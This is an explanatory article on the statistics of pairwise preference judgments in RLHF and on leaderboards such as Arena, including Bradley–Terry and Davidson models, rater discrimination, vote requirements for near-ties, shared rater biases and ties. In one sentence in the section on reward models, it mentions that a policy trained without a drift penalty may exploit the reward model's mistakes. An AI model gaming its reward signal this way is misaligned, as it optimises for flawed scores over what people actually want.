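# How informative pairwise preferences remain when both responses are of high quality

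## How comparisons between two responses are collected and used

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to predict text, then adjust their behaviour using judgments of their responses. The most common judgment is the pairwise comparison, in which a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The rater may be a paid crowd worker, a user of the product, an expert in the subject or another language model (an "LLM judge"). Developers use these comparisons to train models, in a family of methods called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and public leaderboards use them to rank finished models.

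Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a white cotton shirt. One answer recommends hot water, then warns that heat sets the stain, and never gives the steps in order. The other says to blot the stain, rinse it in cold water, apply detergent, and keep the shirt out of the dryer until the mark is gone. Almost any rater would pick the second answer, and that choice reflects a real difference in usefulness. But suppose the first answer were also excellent, giving the same steps slightly more briefly and adding a tip about testing the detergent on a hidden seam. A rater required to choose would still pick one, but it is much less clear what anyone could learn from that choice. As models improve, more pairs look like this second one.

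### From prompt to verdict

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) took prompts mostly from requests that customers had sent to OpenAI's earlier models, and sampled several responses to each. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same model can give many different responses to one prompt. About 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, ranked between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of four contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, but pairs from the same ranking are far from independent. When the team shuffled all the pairs as if they were independent, the model they were training overfitted after a single pass through the data. They got better results by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together during training.

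In an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used a careful procedure to compare summaries of Reddit posts. Each rater read the summaries before the post and wrote down what they seemed to mean, because ambiguities are easier to notice before one knows the story. The rater then read the post and marked, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. The researchers checked raters against one another on a shared pool of questions, which made up 10 to 20% of each rater's work. Most comparisons still went to only one rater, because the team wanted as many labels as possible for its money.

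According to Lambert in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, almost everyone reduces the graded judgments to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. The dataset then no longer distinguishes a strong preference from a near-tie.

The source of the two responses also matters. Stiennon and colleagues drew summaries from several places, including older models, the model then in training and the people who had written the posts. When two of the researchers judged the same pair, they agreed about 80% of the time if the pair compared a basic model's summary with a human-written one, and about 65% of the time if both summaries came from a single model already trained with RLHF. Chance agreement would be 50%. In a more recent example from Lambert, a user saw answers from two test versions of ChatGPT side by side, and the answers were very close.

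### Why raters compare instead of scoring

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reported that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Most later work has followed this reasoning, although a mark out of ten would seem to provide more information than a choice between two responses. The raters compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The claim about consistency came from experience with these raters. The accompanying experiment used computer-generated labels and tested only whether learning from comparisons worked better than learning from scores. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, where the size of the rewards varied a great deal, but neither method was consistently ahead on the Atari games.

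A second reason for using comparisons is that they suit large groups of raters. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they chose comparisons because they could not hold so many different users to one grading standard. A harsh grader and a generous one may give the same answer a 5 and an 8 but still agree on which of two answers is better.

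Standards also change over time, and the evidence for this is stronger. Arena's voters can choose either answer, a tie, or "both are bad", and the last option amounts to an absolute judgment rather than a comparison. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change in that time. From January to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.91 percentage points a month, while the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Individual voters also grew harsher, so a change in who was voting cannot fully explain the rise. In 2023 the stronger model's share fell, though the data for that year cover few votes and a small set of early models. A steady share also shows only that voters chose consistently,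 which they could do even if their choices were wrong.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating preference labels as ground truth, because two reasonable raters may disagree, and a rater may favour a response because it is longer or because it sounds confident even though it is wrong.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

To get from single verdicts to a measure of quality, researchers need an assumption about how verdicts arise. Nearly all of them use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

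P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The left side is the probability that a rater picks response A over response B. The symbols r_A and r_B are the two responses' scores, which can't be observed directly and are meant to be estimated from raters' verdicts. Each score measures a response as an answer to its particular prompt. The symbol σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. It is 55% if A's score is higher by 0.2, 73% if it is higher by 1, and 95% if it is higher by 3.

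The difference r_A − r_B is the quality gap. In the wine-stain example, the muddled answer might score 0 and the good one 3, so about one rater in twenty would pick the muddled one. The two excellent answers might score 3 and 3.2. Raters would then pick the better one 55 times in 100, so a single vote would be only a little better than a guess at identifying it.

Reducing quality to one number is a strong simplification. Lambert lists the factors combined in that number, including helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, as well as the rater's culture and the screen layout. Two excellent answers can differ on several of these in opposite directions, and a score difference near zero may then hide differences that particular readers would care about.

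### What the verdict is used for

In the classic form of RLHF, developers use the rater's choice to train a reward model, which is a language model whose final layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single score. For each pair, they adjust the model to make the rater's choice more probable under the Bradley–Terry formula by minimizing −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w and r_l are the scores of the winner and the loser. Suppose the reward model gives the winner 1.2 and the loser 0.7. The formula then assigns the rater's choice a probability of 62%, and training widens the difference between the scores, with a gradient proportional to the remaining 38%. If the probability had already been 95%, the gradient would have been about an eighth as large. After training on many thousands of pairs, the reward model can score responses that no rater has seen.

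Developers then train the language model, called the policy, to produce responses with high scores. They subtract a penalty when the policy drifts far from its starting point. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that without the penalty the policy may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the objective that RLHF pursues, high reward with a penalty for drift, and worked out what the best policy for any given reward would look like. Turned around, the result expresses the reward of a response y to a prompt x through the policy itself:

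r(x, y) = τ log [π(y given x) / π_ref(y given x)] + a term that depends only on x

Here π is the probability the policy gives the response, π_ref is the probability the starting model gave it, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The formula's last term is very hard to compute, but it is the same for both responses because they answer the same prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only this difference, so DPO can train the policy directly on the verdicts. Training on a verdict raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, and the adjustment is largest where the policy's implied scores put the two in the wrong order.

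Leaderboards apply the formula to whole models. Operators fit one score per model to all its wins and losses and report it on a scale borrowed from chess. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) equates a lead of 400 points with odds of about ten to one. The leads at the top are now tiny. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a summary of the Arena table by the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists the first model at 1527 points and the second at 1520 for the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, with the seventh to tenth between 1503 and 1501. On the chess scale, a 7-point lead corresponds to winning 51% of votes, and the gap between first and tenth to about 54%.

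These figures average over everything that users ask, so they do not show that the two responses in each pair are close in quality. Two models can tie overall because their answers are equally good every time, or because one writes much better code and the other much better prose. In the second case, each vote may compare two responses of very different quality.

### Why high quality alone costs no information

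The Bradley–Terry formula contains only the difference between the two scores, so responses that score 0 and 1 produce the same pattern of verdicts as responses that score 10 and 11. Rafailov and colleagues state as a lemma that adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes no preference. Comparisons therefore cannot determine where zero lies, and developers must set it by convention. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that responses written by their contractors scored zero on average.

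If the formula holds, a comparison between two excellent responses is as informative as one between two poor responses with the same gap in quality, because the formula depends only on the gap. Comparisons can therefore become less informative as models improve only if the gaps shrink or raters become less able to see them.

The second channel needs an addition to the formula, because the simple version treats all raters as alike. Liu and colleagues describe a common remedy, which multiplies the gap by a number β for each rater:

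P(A preferred to B) = σ(β × (r_A − r_B))

This β is rater discrimination, which measures how strongly a given gap affects a rater's choices. A rater with β = 1 picks the better response 55% of the time when the gap is 0.2. A rater with β = 5 picks it 73% of the time, as often as the first rater does when the gap is 1. At β = 0, a rater is equally likely to pick either response, whatever the gap.

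A rater's discrimination, β, depends on the kind of task. Liu and colleagues point out that the same person may be reliable on some prompts and much less so on others. High response quality could indirectly make preferences less informative in this way. A rater who can tell a muddled recipe from a clear one may be unable to tell a correct proof from one with a subtle mistake. Even if the two proofs differ widely in quality, β for that rater on that task may be close to zero.

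Verdicts alone are not enough to determine whether a near-even split comes from similar responses or unreliable raters. The formula contains only the product of β and the gap, so a result of 55 to 45 fits both a sharp rater comparing nearly equal responses and a poor rater comparing quite different ones. Distinguishing these cases requires other evidence, such as verdicts from a second group of raters on the same pairs or an independent check of which response is correct. Choosing the wrong response does little harm if the two are almost equal, but if raters are missing a real difference, training on their verdicts leaves the worse response's flaws uncorrected or reinforces them.

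Raters also make some errors no matter how much two responses differ in quality. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, through inattention or slips, which caps accuracy at 95% even when the better response is obvious. These errors weaken every comparison by the same proportion, and collecting more votes averages them out.

Biases that raters share are more troublesome, especially when the quality gap is small. If a group of raters with β = 1 favours the longer response as though length were worth 0.5 points, a shorter response that is better by 2 points still wins 82% of the time instead of 88%. A shorter response that is better by only 0.2 wins 43% of the time, and extra votes from the same group make the wrong result look more certain. On pairs that differ in length, this group's verdicts follow quality only when the gap is larger than 0.5. That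 threshold is the group's noise floor, the quality gap below which error, taste or shortcuts dominate its verdicts. The floor varies with the raters and the task, and it can be high for a group that strongly prefers length or confident prose, even if every member reads with care.

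## How much one comparison can tell

The two excellent answers about the wine stain were 0.2 points apart, and a rater with β = 1 picked the better one 55 times in 100. One such verdict is weak evidence, and the formula with rater discrimination lets us calculate how weak it is and how many more verdicts would make up for it. If A is the better response and Δ = r_A − r_B is the quality gap, a rater picks A with probability p = σ(βΔ).

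### Three measures of a verdict

The most direct measure is how much a verdict reduces uncertainty about which response is better. Someone who knows the size of the gap but thinks each response equally likely to be the better one starts with one bit of uncertainty. After the verdict, the response that the rater picked is the better one with probability p. The remaining uncertainty is the entropy, H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), so the verdict has supplied 1 − H(p) bits. This is one bit if the rater is always right and zero if the rater picks at random. For small gaps, it is close to 0.18(βΔ)² bits.

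An unpredictable verdict is not necessarily informative. Xing (2026) points out in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that a vote that splits 50–50 is as unpredictable as a vote can be, but at β = 0 it carries no information about quality.

Fisher information instead measures how precisely verdicts can estimate Δ. It equals the square of the rate at which p changes with Δ, divided by the variance of a single verdict. The rate of change is βp(1 − p) and the variance is p(1 − p), so one verdict carries information of β²p(1 − p). An estimate of Δ from n verdicts has a standard error of about 1/√(nβ²p(1 − p)). The factor p(1 − p) peaks at one quarter, when both responses are equally likely to win, and falls to zero when the outcome is certain. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare the second case to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little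 about how strong either player is.

The third measure is the number of independent votes needed for the majority to pick the better response 95% of the time. Among n votes, the share for the better response averages p, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). The majority reaches 95% accuracy when p is 1.645 standard deviations above one half, which gives n = 2.71 × p(1 − p)/(p − ½)². When the gap Δ is small, p − ½ is about βΔ/4 and p(1 − p) is about ¼, so n is about 10.8/(βΔ)².

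For a rater with β = 1 the measures come out as follows.

| Quality gap Δ | Chance of picking the better response | Bits about which is better | Fisher information about Δ | Votes for a 95% reliable majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.105 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.197 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.044 | 0.235 | about 42 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.007 | 0.248 | about 270 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.002 | 0.249 | about 1,080 |

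Between the first row and the last, the gap shrinks by a factor of 20 and the number of votes needed grows by a factor of 360. Halving β roughly quadruples the votes required, because β is squared in the formula. At a gap of 0.5, a group with β = 0.5 needs about 172 votes, compared with 42 for a group with β = 1. By the same arithmetic, a 7-point leaderboard lead, like the one between first and second place on Arena in November 2026, would take about 6,700 head-to-head votes to confirm at this level of reliability, and the 26-point lead of first over tenth would take about 480.

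Xing proves that any test that distinguishes a gap of +δ from a gap of −δ with at most a 5% chance of error needs at least 3.2/(βδ)² votes, so no method of counting votes can avoid the inverse-square dependence on the gap. Stopping early reduces the number of votes only by a constant factor. With a gap of 0.1, a team that collected votes until one response led by 30 would be right about 95% of the time and would need about 540 votes on average, instead of 1,080 without early stopping.

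Developers almost never collect even 50 votes on one pair, and in the OpenAI summarization project most pairs got a single vote. A reward model partly makes up for this by pooling votes that bear on the same feature across many pairs. If putting the steps in order improves answers to thousands of prompts, a thousand votes spread over a thousand prompts can establish that order matters. Pooling helps much less with a fault specific to one response, such as a single wrong step in a proof.

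### Why near-ties tell most about the gap and least about its direction

As the gap in the table shrinks from 2 to 0.1, the Fisher information more than doubles, while the number of bits about which response is better falls by a factor of more than 250. Verdicts on the closest pairs are therefore the most informative by the first measure and the least informative by the second.

Suppose a team collects 100 votes on each of two pairs, one with a gap of 2 and the other with a gap of 0.1. The standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.31 for the first pair and 0.20 for the second, so the estimate is more precise for the near-tie. But an estimate of 2 is more than six standard errors from zero, which leaves almost no doubt about which response is better. An estimate of 0.1 is only half a standard error from zero, and the majority will pick the wrong response about three times in ten.

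Determining which response is better requires a standard error well below the quality gap between them. The standard error falls only with the square root of the number of votes, so halving the gap quadruples the number of votes needed. The Fisher information per vote is already near its ceiling of β²/4, so it can barely rise to compensate. Near-ties therefore help place responses accurately on a scale, but they help very little in deciding which of the two to prefer. Most training data come from asking for that preference only once per pair.

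A single vote also carries almost no information about the size of the gap if nobody knows beforehand which response is better, because the first response listed has an even chance of winning whatever the gap. The size can be estimated only from how often raters agree over repeated votes on the same pair, and even that gives only βΔ. Xing measured this in an existing dataset where 25 people made 31,854 choices between two rotated bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true gap was known for every trial. One choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer and 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was.

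People's response times carried 0.035 bits of information about the size of the gap, hundreds of times as much as their choices did. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. Annotation platforms often log response times already, so including them in the data takes little extra work. It is uncertain whether they would be as informative for two essays, since a rater may be slow because the essays are close in quality or because they are long.

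### Where discrimination comes from

The idea behind β is older than the Bradley–Terry formula. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone set out to explain why a person shown the same two objects on different occasions does not always choose the same one. The objects could be weights, shades of grey or samples of handwriting. Thurstone proposed that each look at an object produces an impression on a mental scale, and that the impression varies from one look to the next. The average impression is the object's scale value. The spread around that average, which Thurstone called the discriminal dispersion, is larger for more ambiguous objects. A person picks the worse object whenever its impression happens to rank above that of the better one.

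Thurstone's law turns the observed share of choices into a distance on the scale:

q₁ − q₂ = x √(d₁² + d₂² − 2r d₁d₂)

Here q₁ and q₂ are the scale values, d₁ and d₂ the two dispersions, and r the correlation between the two impressions in a single judgment. The number x is the share of choices converted into standard deviations of a bell curve, so it is 0 for a share of 50%, 0.25 for 60% and 1.28 for 90%. The square root is the spread of the perceived difference, and rater discrimination is in effect the inverse of that spread. The logistic curve in the Bradley–Terry formula has almost the same shape as Thurstone's bell-curve version, and β = 1 corresponds to a spread of about 1.8. A gap of 0.1 is one eighteenth of that spread.

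The simplest version of the law, which Thurstone called Case V, gives every object the same dispersion. The fuller version allows some responses to be harder to judge than others, which a single β per rater does not. *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, a companion paper by Thurstone, gives an example with three specimens, A, B and C, where each specimen's dispersion is one and a half times that of the one before. People prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B 71% of the time, but the distance from B to C is one and a half times the distance from A to B. Similarly, two long technical answers could differ more in quality than two short ones and still split the raters in the same proportion.

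The correlation r helps explain why comparisons can work better than scores. A rater in a generous mood thinks better of both specimens, and the generosity cancels when the rater compares them. If both dispersions are 1, raising r from 0 to 0.8 cuts the variance of the perceived difference from 2 to 0.4, so settling a near-tie takes only a fifth as many votes. Contrast lowers r, because a very fine specimen can make its neighbour look worse than usual. Thurstone expected this effect to be slight for complex material such as handwriting.

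Thurstone also saw that a 55% share and a 99% share should not count equally when estimating a scale, so he weighted each by the inverse square of its standard error. This gives the 55% share about nine times the weight of the 99% share. The weight is the normal-distribution counterpart of the Fisher information in the table.

### How much raters differ

In Xing's data on rotated bars, people's discrimination ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 per step of difference, a factor of six. On the same pair of bars, one step apart, the least discriminating person would be right 61% of the time and the most discriminating 94%. A reliable majority would take about 53 votes from people like the first, or 3 from people like the second.

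LLM judges seem to differ even more. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) used only the judges' verdicts to jointly estimate each judge's discrimination and the scores of the models being compared. They could do this because many judges saw the same models, but only the ratios between judges' values are meaningful. In a mixed pool of eight judges, the values ranged from 0.046 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 to 3.511 for a version of Kimi K2, with Mixtral 8x7B at 0.447. By the square rule, one vote from the Kimi model on a near-tie is worth about 60 from Mixtral and thousands from the distilled DeepSeek model.

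Treating all these judges as equal gave a ranking that correlated at 0.83 with the ranking from the full dataset. Allowing for differences in the judges' discrimination raised the correlation to 0.92, but this comparison somewhat favors that method because it also produced the reference ranking. In a more independent check against human votes on Arena's early models, the correlations were 0.970 with equal weights and 0.996 when the fit allowed for discrimination. In simulations with unequal judges, the equal-weight analysis's error margins kept shrinking as data were added, but its scores stayed biased.

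Xu and colleagues say that a judge's estimated discrimination measures how strongly the judge's choices follow the ranking produced by the fit itself. A high estimate therefore does not prove that the judge is right. If most of the judges prefer long answers, a judge who reliably prefers long answers will get a high estimate. Their model also gives each judge a single value that applies to all kinds of tasks. *Who can we trust?* (2026) loosens this by also fitting a version with separate values for each aspect of quality.

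### Careless verdicts

A rater with low discrimination compares both responses but has trouble telling which is better, while a careless rater picks one without looking at either. If a share ε of verdicts are coin flips, the chance of picking the better response becomes (1 − ε)σ(βΔ) + ε/2. This multiplies the better response's lead over 50% by 1 − ε and the Fisher information at Δ = 0 by (1 − ε)², so the number of votes needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − ε)². With the 10% that Christiano and colleagues assumed, the information falls to 0.81 of its original value, and the 1,080 votes needed for a gap of 0.1 become about 1,330. With 30% careless verdicts, the number of votes needed roughly doubles.

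For larger gaps, the effect of careless verdicts depends on whether the goal is to identify the better response or to measure the gap. With a gap of 2 and 10% careless verdicts, it takes 5 votes to identify the better response about as reliably as 3 would without carelessness. The Fisher information about the gap's size falls further than it does for small gaps, to 64% of its value without carelessness, because the size is estimated from how often the worse response wins, and accidental votes for that response obscure how often it would otherwise win.

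Vote counts on near-ties can't distinguish carelessness from low discrimination. A rater with β = 2 who guesses half the time produces the same pattern as a careful rater with β = 1. But on an easy pair, with a gap of 5, the careful rater is right 99% of the time and the guesser 75%. A dataset of only close pairs therefore gives developers little chance to tell which raters to drop and which merely have a hard job.

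The same squared relationship applies to ranking many items. In *Adversarial Top-K Ranking*, Suh, Tan and Zhao (2016) show that if only a share η of verdicts follows the Bradley–Terry formula and the rest are random, the number of comparisons needed grows as 1/η². If the rest are systematically reversed, it grows as 1/(2η − 1)². With 30% of verdicts affected, random verdicts about double the number of comparisons needed, and reversed ones multiply it by about six. These figures assume that the analyst knows η. The guarantee is much weaker when η has to be estimated from the data, and Suh and colleagues leave open whether a better method could achieve the stronger guarantee in that case.

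In practice, moderate guessing may matter less than this suggests. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, simulated ranking items from a fixed number of comparisons and replaced 30% of the outcomes with random choices. At moderate noise levels, this had little effect on the ranking, probably because the items in most pairs in a typical list are far enough apart to be ranked correctly with half the information. A list of only excellent responses would have fewer such pairs.

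### Why more votes do not remove shared bias

Everything so far assumes that raters err independently, so that errors in opposite directions cancel, but a shared bias, like the preference for length described earlier, does not cancel. Xing writes the log-odds of a verdict, ln(p/(1 − p)), as η + βΔ, where η now stands for a default that raters lean towards regardless of quality. More votes improve the estimate of the sum but cannot separate η from βΔ, and if η is negative and larger in magnitude than βΔ, the votes converge on the wrong answer.

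In the group that values length at 0.5 points, a single rater picks the shorter response only 43% of the time when it is better by 0.2 points. Majority voting among such raters makes the result worse, since a majority of 25 picks the better response about 23% of the time and a majority of 101 about 7%.

Biases can make votes less informative even when their direction varies from pair to pair. Suppose an incidental feature of each pair, such as a striking opening line, sways all the raters slightly towards one of the two responses. If this gives their errors a correlation of ρ, n votes are only as informative as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, that number can never exceed 10, however many people vote. Ten independent votes are plenty at a gap of 2 but nearly useless at a gap of 0.1. Repeated calls to one LLM judge are an obvious example of correlated votes, since they share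 all of that judge's biases. Xu and colleagues assume that different judges make independent errors, and list correlated errors among similar judges as a problem for later work.

Thurstone extended the law from one observer to a group with a similar reservation. He thought the extension was safe unless the group was split by prejudices about particular features of the specimens. Users are split in this way when some want brief answers and others want thorough ones.

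### Ranking many close items

Developers often want the best few of many responses, or an ordering of many models. The number of comparisons they need then depends on the closest distinction they have to make. In *Spectral MLE*, Chen and Suh (2015) studied how to find the best K of n items by comparing randomly chosen pairs. They proved that this requires on the order of n log n/Δ_K² comparisons in total, and gave a method that achieves it. Each item has a score, and the odds that one item beats another are the ratio of their scores. Δ_K is the gap between the Kth and (K+1)th highest scores, divided by the highest score.

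Suppose a developer samples 16 responses and wants the best 4. Halving the gap between the fourth and fifth best roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed, even if the other responses are easy to place. Ranking the 4 winners also requires a large enough gap between each of them and the next. A better statistical method won't reduce the number of comparisons much. *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking* (2017) shows that two standard ways of estimating scores already reach the limit.

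These results are for pairs drawn at random, and a learner that chooses each pair based on earlier results might do better. Researchers call this problem dueling bandits, and they usually aim to find the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other one head to head. Adaptive choice helps when the gaps are unequal. An option can't be the Condorcet winner if any other option beats it, so a learner can eliminate a mediocre response by comparing it with whichever response beats it most clearly, which need not be the best one. In *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, Saad and Thuot (2026) build a procedure around such comparisons and show that it is close to the best possible.

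When all the options are close, none loses clearly enough to be ruled out quickly. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026) covers the case where, in every pair, one option beats the other with probability 50% plus the same margin d. Finding the best of N options with error probability δ then takes on the order of N log(1/δ)/d² comparisons, even if the learner knows d in advance. An older bound in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (2015) has the same form for a single pair of nearly equal options. Responses from one well-trained model are likely to resemble the case where all options are close more than the case where choosing comparisons adaptively helps.

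If a developer will accept any response within a tolerance t of the best, the number of comparisons needed depends on t instead of the true gap. *The Sample Complexity of Best-k Items Selection from Pairwise Comparisons* (2020) proves that on the order of n log(k/δ)/t² comparisons are necessary and sufficient to choose k items from n. A generous tolerance makes sense for two excellent answers to a question about laundry, but less so when the small difference that raters perceive might hide a large one.

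### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that β is the same for every pair being compared. In an example from Xing where it is not, responses A, B and C have true scores of 2, 1 and 0. Raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. Every majority is correct, but a Bradley–Terry fit with equal numbers of votes on each pair ranks B above A because B beats C by such a wide margin. Something like this could happen if A were a correct but plainly written proof, B a polished proof with a subtle gap, and C an obviously bad one. More votes would not correct the ranking, because the error comes from fitting all the pairs to one scale.

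Some evidence suggests that real votes do not fit on one scale. Xing tested 15,001 Arena votes on 74 pairs of models for cycles, patterns such as A beating B by more than their records against C would imply. Cycles made up 4.2% of the variation, against 2.5% expected from chance, and chance alone would produce a share that high less than 1% of the time. The cycles may come from combining different users and kinds of prompts rather than from uneven attention, and the result weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. After a correction for noise, the misfit is about 0.0013 bits per vote, which is negligible beside the 0.47 bits in a vote at a gap of 2 but close to the 0.002 bits in a vote at a gap of 0.1. When models are nearly equal, the error from using a single score can therefore be as large as the signal.

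When models are equally good, their ranking can depend on how many comparisons each one took part in. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, simulated three models that answered yes or no at random. All three had an accuracy of 50%, but the Bradley–Terry ranking consistently favoured the one that had taken part in more comparisons. In their other experiments, rankings took many more comparisons to stabilise when a large share ended in ties.

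The formula also assumes that raters faithfully report even the slightest difference they perceive. Thurstone made the same assumption, and judged it "probably not absolutely correct" for very small differences. His law applied only where people had to choose one object or the other and could not call them equal.

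## Ties, forced choices and shortcuts when two responses look equally good

A rater who sees no difference between two excellent answers can choose a tie if the form offers one. Otherwise, the rater has to pick a winner, and may do so by guessing, by searching until they find a reason to prefer one, or by relying on something easy to see, such as length, tone or order. In a dataset that lists only winners and losers, these choices look like ordinary preferences.

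### Adding ties to the formula

In the Bradley–Terry formula, one response always wins. The statistician Roger Davidson extended it in 1970 to allow a third outcome. Edwards (2025), in *Drawn Games and Tied Pools*, reviews the model as a way of rating chess players. Written in terms of the quality gap Δ, with β = 1, it becomes:

P(A preferred) = e^(Δ/2) / (e^(Δ/2) + e^(−Δ/2) + ν)

P(tie) = ν / (e^(Δ/2) + e^(−Δ/2) + ν)

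The number ν (nu) measures how readily raters call ties, and setting it to 0 reduces the formula to Bradley–Terry. With ν = 1, raters call a tie a third of the time when the responses are equal. For the two good wine-stain answers, 0.2 points apart, 37% would pick the better one, 33% would call a tie and 30% would pick the other. With a gap of 2 points, the shares are 67%, 24% and 9%.

If the form has no tie option, the effect depends on how raters who would have called a tie choose instead. If they flip a coin, the better wine-stain answer wins 53% of the votes, and it takes about 610 votes for the majority to be right 95% of the time, compared with about 405, counting ties, when the form has a tie option. If they have a faint impression that is right as often as the other raters' verdicts, the better answer wins 55% of the votes and 270 are enough, so forcing a choice helps. If they choose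 by length, the majority may favor the worse answer.

Oddly, draws between two players don't affect the gap in strength that Davidson's model estimates, though most people would take them as a sign that the players are close. Edwards illustrates this with two sets of games. In the first, one player wins 48 games and loses 24. In the second, a player wins 32, loses 8 and draws 32. The two have the same score if a draw counts as half a win, but the model estimates a strength ratio of 48/24 = 2 for the first and 32/8 = 4 for the second, or gaps of 0.69 and 1.39. Edwards recommends first estimating the strengths, with each draw as half a win, and then estimating how readily the players draw.

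Researchers who train reward models sometimes count ties the same way. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) treats each tie as half a vote for each side when combining several raters' verdicts. Its data include HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public sets of human comparisons from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Other researchers drop ties altogether, which makes close pairs look easier to settle. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) calculated that a 90% chance of detecting a difference between two fairly close models on Arena would take 186 votes with ties dropped and 300 with ties counted as half votes. Part of that increase arises only because the 186 excludes the ties that voters cast along the way.

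The choice of tie model may matter less when there is an outside standard. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked experts to compare Chinese paintings, with ties allowed, and analysed the verdicts with both Davidson's model and the Elo system from chess. They anchored both methods to paintings that the experts had also scored and agreed on, and the two rankings correlated at 0.995. On a five-point scale, the two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.16 points with the anchors and 0.28 without them.

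### Why voters call ties

All these methods treat a tie as evidence about the two competitors. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, suspected that a tie on a chatbot leaderboard is better evidence about the prompt. If a question is easy enough, any two models will answer it equally well, however different they are.

They tested this on three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena: 106,000 on 55 text models, 24,000 on 13 models that search the web, and 30,000 on 17 models that read images. Between 30 and 40% of the votes in each set were draws. They went through the votes in order and predicted each outcome (win, loss or draw) from the models' current ratings before updating them. They did this with four rating systems: Elo, Glicko-2, an online version of Bradley–Terry, and TrueSkill. All four normally move the two models' ratings closer together after a draw.

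When the researchers skipped the updates for draws, predictions improved in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and rating system, even though the outcomes to predict still included draws. The average relative gain was 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley–Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. These gains are small, and accuracy was modest. Elo's best result was a rise from 42.8% to 45.1% on the image models. Skipping the same number of updates at random made no difference, so the improvement did not come from using fewer votes. Predictions of draws also improved.

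To find out what draws were associated with, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rate the prompts of 3,000 text votes for difficulty and subjectivity, each from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on prompts with a difficulty of 0, and 1.35 times as likely on those with a subjectivity of 0, which have a definite answer. The most subjective prompts produced somewhat fewer draws than average, and the ratings in between made no clear difference. The gap between the two models' own ratings hardly mattered. Draws were noticeably less likely only among the 10% of votes with the widest gaps, where the risk ratio was between 0.89 and 0.96.

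That last result is weaker evidence against the usual reading of draws than it seems, because Davidson's model would also predict it. With ν = 1, models with equal ratings draw 33% of the time, those 100 points apart 32%, and those 200 points apart 30%. Draw rates can therefore depend on how close the ratings are and still look almost unrelated to it when most of the models are fairly close. The same calculation still supports the practical advice of Tang and colleagues. If equal and slightly unequal models draw about equally often, a draw is poor evidence that two models are equal, and a rating system should not change their ratings much because of it.

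Lee found a stronger connection between ties and how closely matched the models were. Among pairs of Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes, the typical tie rate was 11.4%, but it was 21.1% when the stronger model won no more than 60% of the decisive votes. The correlation between a pair's tie rate and the stronger model's lead was −0.575. One likely reason for the stronger connection is that many of Lee's pairs were badly mismatched, with the stronger model typically winning about 82% of decisive votes. Lee also compared average tie rates for whole pairs, while Tang and colleagues looked at single votes, where the prompt can have more influence. A close match can raise a pair's overall tie rate even if the prompt mostly determines which of its votes are ties.

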